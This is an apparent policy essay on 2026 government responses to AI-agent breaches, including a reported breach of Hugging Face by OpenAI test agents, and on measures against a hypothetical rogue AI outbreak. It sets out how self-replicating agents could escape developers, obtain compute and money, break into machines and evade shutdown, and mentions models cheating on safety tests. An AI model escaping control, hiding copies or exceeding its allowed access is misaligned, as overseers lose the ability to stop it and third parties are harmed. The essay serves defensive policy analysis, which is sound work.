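Government responses in 2026 mainly targeted frontier companies. The June directive applied to Anthropic alone, the accord involved six large companies, and most of the bills in Congress applied only above high thresholds for revenue, spending or risk. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts anyone who runs or offers a model only for personal, academic or noncommercial use. The executive order directed prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers, but this covered crimes, not ordinary hobby projects. The restrictions on OpenClaw in Asian offices and Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over its shopping agent affected users more directly, but neither was a response to these breaches.

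The measures that took effect were weaker than those lawmakers proposed. The federal measures on frontier models were voluntary, at least formally, except for the June directive, which restricted access to a product because of a disputed flaw in its safeguards. No comparable federal order followed the July breach, in which models had actually entered another company's systems.

Open-weight models remained outside the White House framework, which depends on cooperation from American developers, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. They recommended keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight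 AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They also recommended developing American open models. The proposed restrictions are narrower than a general ban, but they could still deprive some defenders of the kind of model that Hugging Face used in July, unless American open models were good enough to replace it.

Hobbyists may have escaped blame partly because OpenAI traced the attack to its own laboratory and disclosed it. For five days after its announcement, Hugging Face publicly left open whether the attacker had used a company's hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Without OpenAI's disclosure, lawmakers might have spent the rest of the summer looking for an anonymous hacker with a downloaded model.

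## What governments could do after a rogue AI outbreak and what each measure would reach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 depended on tests that OpenAI could stop. In a rogue AI outbreak, copies of the AI would run on machines that no single company controlled. Governments would have to remove those copies and make a second outbreak less likely, and few measures would do both.

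### The causal chain

An outbreak would have five main causes, and governments could act on any of them:

1. A developer trains a model that is able to copy itself and keep the copies running. The model must also be inclined to spread, because of its training or because somebody tells it to.
2. The model gets out of its developer's control. Its agents may escape, a thief may copy its weights, or the developer may publish them.
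3. The agents obtain computing power and the money to pay for it.
4. They find poorly protected machines and break in.
5. Defenders find the copies too slowly to keep up.

The first two causes determine whether an outbreak starts, and the other three determine how fast it grows. However, agents with plenty of money might not need to break into anything.

The company that hosts a model can cut off agents that have copied only the software connecting the model to its tools, since they still depend on the company to run the model, but it can't cut off agents that have also copied the weights and run the model themselves.

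Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The places that could host an outbreak are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the data centers that could have trained the model. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, a personal newsletter, judged in September that no frontier model could yet complete the whole process of replication, mainly because of identity checks and the difficulty of staying on a machine. If that is right, routine identity checks on new customers are already a useful defense.

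### An invented outbreak

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 rogue agents are loose. In each period, every agent makes an average of 1.5 copies that last into the next period, and defenders then delete the original. Of these copies, 0.2 are on hobbyists' machines, 0.8 on rented servers and 0.5 on compromised computers. The outbreak grows if each agent makes more than one lasting copy on average and shrinks if it makes fewer.

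| Situation | Hobbyists' machines | Rented servers | Compromised computers | Copies per agent | Agents after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | About 57,700 |
| Ban on hobbyists' agents | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | About 13,800 |
| Other two routes halved, no ban | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.85 | About 200 |
| Other two routes halved, successor model twice as good at spreading | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.7 | About 201,600 |

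The ban on hobbyists cuts the number of agents after ten periods by about three quarters, but the outbreak still grows. To make it shrink, defenders have to prevent more than a third of the copying (1 − 1/1.5), and hobbyists' machines account for only 13 percent. The ban would do even less if half of the copies blocked on those machines ended up on rented servers instead, since each agent would then still make 1.4 copies.

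Faster detection would reduce copying by every route, so defenders would not need to know which route mattered most. If agents copy themselves at a steady rate, deleting each one in half the time would halve the average number of copies it makes, for example from 1.5 to 0.75.

The successor model undoes the progress because it doubles all three figures. Even if the government had also banned hobbyists' agents, the successor would make 1.3 copies. A government that contains one outbreak must also consider which models companies are about to build or release.

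A ban on hobbyists' agents could be the best measure available if the figures were different. Suppose the agents spread mainly through an add-on popular with hobbyists, so that 80% of the copies are on hobbyists' machines and 20% are on rented servers. With the ban, each agent would make an average of only 0.7 copies, and the outbreak would shrink without any other measure.

### What each measure would stop

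The numbers in parentheses refer to the five causes above.

| Measure | Stops | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on hobbyists' agents (2, 3) | Careless releases and copies on hobbyists' machines | Companies, criminals and compromised computers | Ends much harmless use |
| Registration of agents (5) | Little directly, but officials can warn owners | Copies that nobody registered | Fees and less privacy for owners who comply |
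| Takedowns (5) | Copies that defenders have located | Hidden copies and uncooperative hosts | Mistaken shutdowns of lawful services |
| Checks on compute customers (3) | Many copies on rented servers | Stolen identities, foreign providers and compromised computers | Paperwork and less privacy for customers |
| Patching (4) | Break-ins through known flaws, whichever model is responsible | Unknown flaws and machines that nobody maintains | Labor and interruptions |
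| Lab security (2) | Thefts of weights and some escapes | Weights that a developer publishes | Slower research |
| Oversight of internal deployment (1, 2) | Unsafe tests and unsupervised agents at companies | Models already outside the company | Staff time and outside audits |
| Limits on frontier development (1) | Some more capable successors | Models already in circulation | Delays useful models, including ones for defense |

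The case for banning hobbyists' agents depends on what started the outbreak. If a hobbyist's agent started it, a ban might prevent other careless releases and remove some of the places where copies can run. It would not reach the copies on servers and compromised computers, and anyone willing to break the law could still run the same model.

A ban on hobbyists running AI agents would be overbroad, since most of their agents sort email or write code. A narrower rule could forbid running agents that can rent servers or spend money without approval. It would cover these dangerous agents no matter who ran them, and leave most hobby projects alone.

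Registration would burden owners less than a ban but would also achieve less. As with drones, careful owners are the most likely to comply. A register would be most useful if rogue agents were spreading through a flaw in a popular agent program, because officials could tell registered owners to update it.

Checks on compute customers would suit the hypothetical outbreak better, since rented servers host more than half of the new copies in it. But the checks would have to cover small customers, because a single server with eight AI chips can run many large open-weight models. Such a server performs roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second, one ten-thousandth of the reporting threshold for computing clusters in President Biden's 2023 order. Providers could limit the burden by checking only customers who rent AI chips, not everyone who hosts a website.

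Patching restricts nobody, and it also protects against human criminals. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that organizations would have to improve their security "with unprecedented speed", according to Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI*. OpenAI caused the breach and sells models that defenders could use, but the advice is sound. Patching would not be enough to end the invented outbreak, because even if defenders secured every vulnerable computer, each agent would still make one copy elsewhere and the outbreak would stay the same size.

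Lab security and oversight of internal deployment could not recall copies that had already escaped, but they could help prevent the next outbreak, and they would burden a few companies instead of millions of users. A Bloomberg editorial, republished by Advisor Perspectives as *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem*, recommends outside audits of developers' security and of the environments in which they test models with advanced hacking abilities. It mentions a Meta model that breached another company's service after Meta accidentally gave it internet access. An auditor might have noticed that access before the test began.

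### Schneier's case for defense first

Bruce Schneier, a critic of airport "security theater", calls all attempts to control AI models "futile" in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026). He includes limits on who may use a model, export controls, blocked queries, kill switches and pauses in research. Most of these measures apply in only one country, and most do not affect models that people run on their own machines.

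Schneier's main evidence is that the necessary abilities are already widespread. The Czech company Aisle reproduced the flaw-finding results of Anthropic's Mythos with a smaller, cheaper model and more sophisticated software around it. Schneier also cites Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, and estimates that any remaining American lead is only a few months.

He concludes that defenders need the best models and that the US government should make clear it will not ban models with advanced hacking abilities. He expects this need to grow because newer models will attack software that older models wrote, and defenders with only older models will fall behind.

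This is a strong argument against restricting a single company's product, as the government did with Fable 5. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* also asks whether such restrictions control a capability or only determine who can use it easily. But Schneier's conclusion is too sweeping, because a measure can shrink an outbreak without covering every model. In the invented example, halving two of the three routes was enough.

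His list also leaves out checks on compute customers and better containment of tests, although he calls the July breach a major security failure. Both could work even if many models had the same abilities. A delay of a few months may also be worth having. Defenders could use it to fix flaws, provided they had access to the restricted model and attackers did not. Just Security accepts that export controls can gain time but doubts that they can decide which country leads in AI.

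### Limiting what agents may do

The Bloomberg editorial agrees with Schneier that defenders should have the best models, but it would restrict features that make large attacks possible, such as unsupervised internet connections and access to passwords. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026) calls for enforceable limits on agents' authority, mandatory incident reports and independent evaluation before deployment.

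Rules like these can apply to any agent, whoever built the model. They could also be fairly narrow, since they would barely affect a program that only looks for flaws in its owner's code.

In June, Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) had already argued that nobody can list every restriction an agent needs. For example, an agent that is supposed to book a seat on a full flight might hack the airline. This problem is serious for written instructions but less serious for limits outside the agent, because an agent with no means of payment cannot buy computing power, however it interprets its task. But OpenAI's agents got around technical barriers too, so one barrier is not enough. Hetzscholdt recommends making sure people can separately withdraw an agent's passwords, money, computing power and network access. If one control failed, the others might still hold.

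Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose limits inside the model. They divide agency into three parts: how rigidly a system holds its preferences, how independently it works, and how persistently it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles. Their "agency sliders" would adjust each part as follows:

1. Researchers record the numbers inside a model as it works through tasks that involve, for example, high or low persistence.
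2. They train a simple statistical test, called a probe, to find the pattern in those numbers that goes with persistence.
3. While the model is running, software adds or subtracts some of that pattern until a second probe gives the desired reading.

Regulators could then set a lower limit for an agent that controls a power station than for a research assistant, and a ceiling for all agents. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings. Such a rule would regulate an agent's capabilities, which are more relevant than the computing power used to train it.

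However, Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the sliders they propose still need testing on different models and tasks. The ceiling on persistence could also weaken useful agents, since persistence helps an agent finish a long repair job as well as get past a security barrier. Anyone running an open-weight model could also leave the slider out.

Limits on agents do more to prevent an outbreak than to end one. A company can restrict its own agents, but rogue copies would have no owner who would comply with the limits.

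### Limiting frontier development

Others would address the first cause by slowing the training of more capable models. Siskind (2026), a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, reports that Anthropic warned in June 2026 that its models were close to being able to improve themselves without human involvement, and that a temporary global pause was therefore needed. Siskind objects that AI executives issue such warnings while continuing to build the systems they warn about. That criticism is fair, but it also supports a binding limit, because a company that sincerely wanted to stop might not want to stop alone.

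Of the measures in the table, only limits on frontier development directly address the successor in the invented outbreak. Those limits would be imperfect because developers in other countries might continue, and Aisle's result suggests that better software can make an existing model more dangerous. A pause would also do nothing about copies already in circulation.

A general pause would delay models that nobody has shown to be dangerous, along with their benefits to medicine and security. A narrower rule could require a developer to stop training or releasing a model if tests show that the model can obtain its own weights, install them elsewhere and pay for computing power. The developer could resume once the model had adequate safeguards. This rule would block fewer harmless projects than a general pause, but it would work only if models could not cheat on the tests.

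### Where export controls can reach open-weight models

If export controls work only at the right chokepoints, as Khawam argues, a government's options change significantly once a model's weights are published. Before publication, it could require a safety test or license from a developer within its jurisdiction. Afterwards, it could still restrict the chips that a foreign developer needs to train a successor, but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

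An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews of open-weight models would achieve little unless the government also banned dangerous models that failed. It cites the journalist Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Peng's objection is convincing for a model already online, but much less so for one still on its developer's servers.

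Hosted models are easier to restrict because their weights usually stay in the United States when foreign customers use them, as another Tech Policy Press article explains. The government can order the company to end that access. This would stop rogue agents that depended on the company's servers, but not agents that had copied the weights.

The Trump administration has reportedly considered licensing restrictions on Moonshot and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to a September article in Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations warned against broad restrictions on open models. Liability could keep some rogue copies off American servers, but only if they used a Chinese model. It would also affect every lawful user of those models, including defenders like Hugging Face. Just Security recommends assessing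 each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release, which would target risk more precisely than a rule based on the developer's nationality.

### Cutting power and shutting down the internet

During an outbreak, officials might first try to switch the agents off. Colgan and colleagues describe six increasingly drastic steps:

| Step | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| Detect the activity | The agent hides it, or nobody is watching carefully |
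| Disconnect the agent and cancel its passwords | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
| Shut down the data center | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Officials miss a connection or lack clear legal authority |
| Cut off grid electricity | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent moves abroad |

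Cutting the power is most useful when a moderately dangerous agent is running at a known site and its developer cannot stop it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that even then, American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. In two recent incidents, backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Proposed laws focus on who should decide to stop a system and give too little detail on how to stop it.

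Speed matters because an agent may move before a court order arrives. If each period in the hypothetical outbreak lasted a day, a single agent would have about 17 descendants after a week, so an order that took a week would close one site out of many.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) assessed three options for a much worse emergency, in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government.

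The first measure is to shut down the internet by disrupting the systems that direct traffic or translate website names into addresses, or by physically disconnecting equipment. This could slow the rogue AI's spread and coordination, but it would badly disrupt essential services and probably would not work completely. *How to kill a rogue AI*, a Vox article about Vermeer's research, explains that there are too many undersea cables and backup routes to cut them all. A shutdown would also make it harder for defenders to distribute patches and warn one another.

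The second option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating an electromagnetic pulse that could send damaging voltages through electronic equipment. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a pulse strong enough to do this over about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would therefore take about 150 explosions. A metal building without windows could cut the field inside to a tenth of its strength, so some data centers might survive while the electricity grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

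The third option is to release specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue AI. They could be more precise than the other two, but nobody knows whether they would work, and people could lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on preventing and planning for the scenario. All three are symptom-level measures, since none would stop a developer from training another dangerous model. Shutting down the internet and using nuclear weapons would also be far more overbroad than anything in the earlier cases. They could make sense only if the alternative were worse and officials had good reason to think they would hurt the AI more than its human opponents.

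### Triggers agreed in advance

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior US national security officials. They first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source, and about a week later in the scenario they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. They preferred very different and often incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Participants wanted faster ways to identify the attacker, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan made before the crisis.

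AI companies have begun similar planning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. A government plan would also need a trigger, a condition that automatically starts an agreed response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the triggers in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require harm to have occurred. SB 53 requires harm even for a theft of model weights. By the time a theft caused harm, copies of the model could be running in several countries.

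International health rules offer a better model. Governments must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, without waiting for an epidemic. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar rule for stolen model weights and for any case in which a developer loses control of its AI. Early triggers are most justified when there is little time to act, severe and permanent harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. A rogue AI outbreak could meet all three conditions.

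They also recommend assessing incidents with a common cause together, as EU rules already require banks to do with computer failures. Otherwise, agents could use a little computing power on each of 10,000 machines without causing enough damage on any one to trigger a response.

Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents and found that they worked well for sudden, severe events but less well for harms that built up gradually. Ten incidents are too few to show how often such triggers would cause false alarms. To limit the harm from a false alarm, the first response could be modest. If someone found a model's weights running without authorization, the developer might have to help cloud companies recognize the copies, and those companies might have to search for them and suspend suspicious accounts for a few days. Longer shutdowns, or a temporary ban on a particular kind of agent,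 could require evidence that the copies were spreading through whatever was being shut down or banned, and could expire unless officials renewed them.
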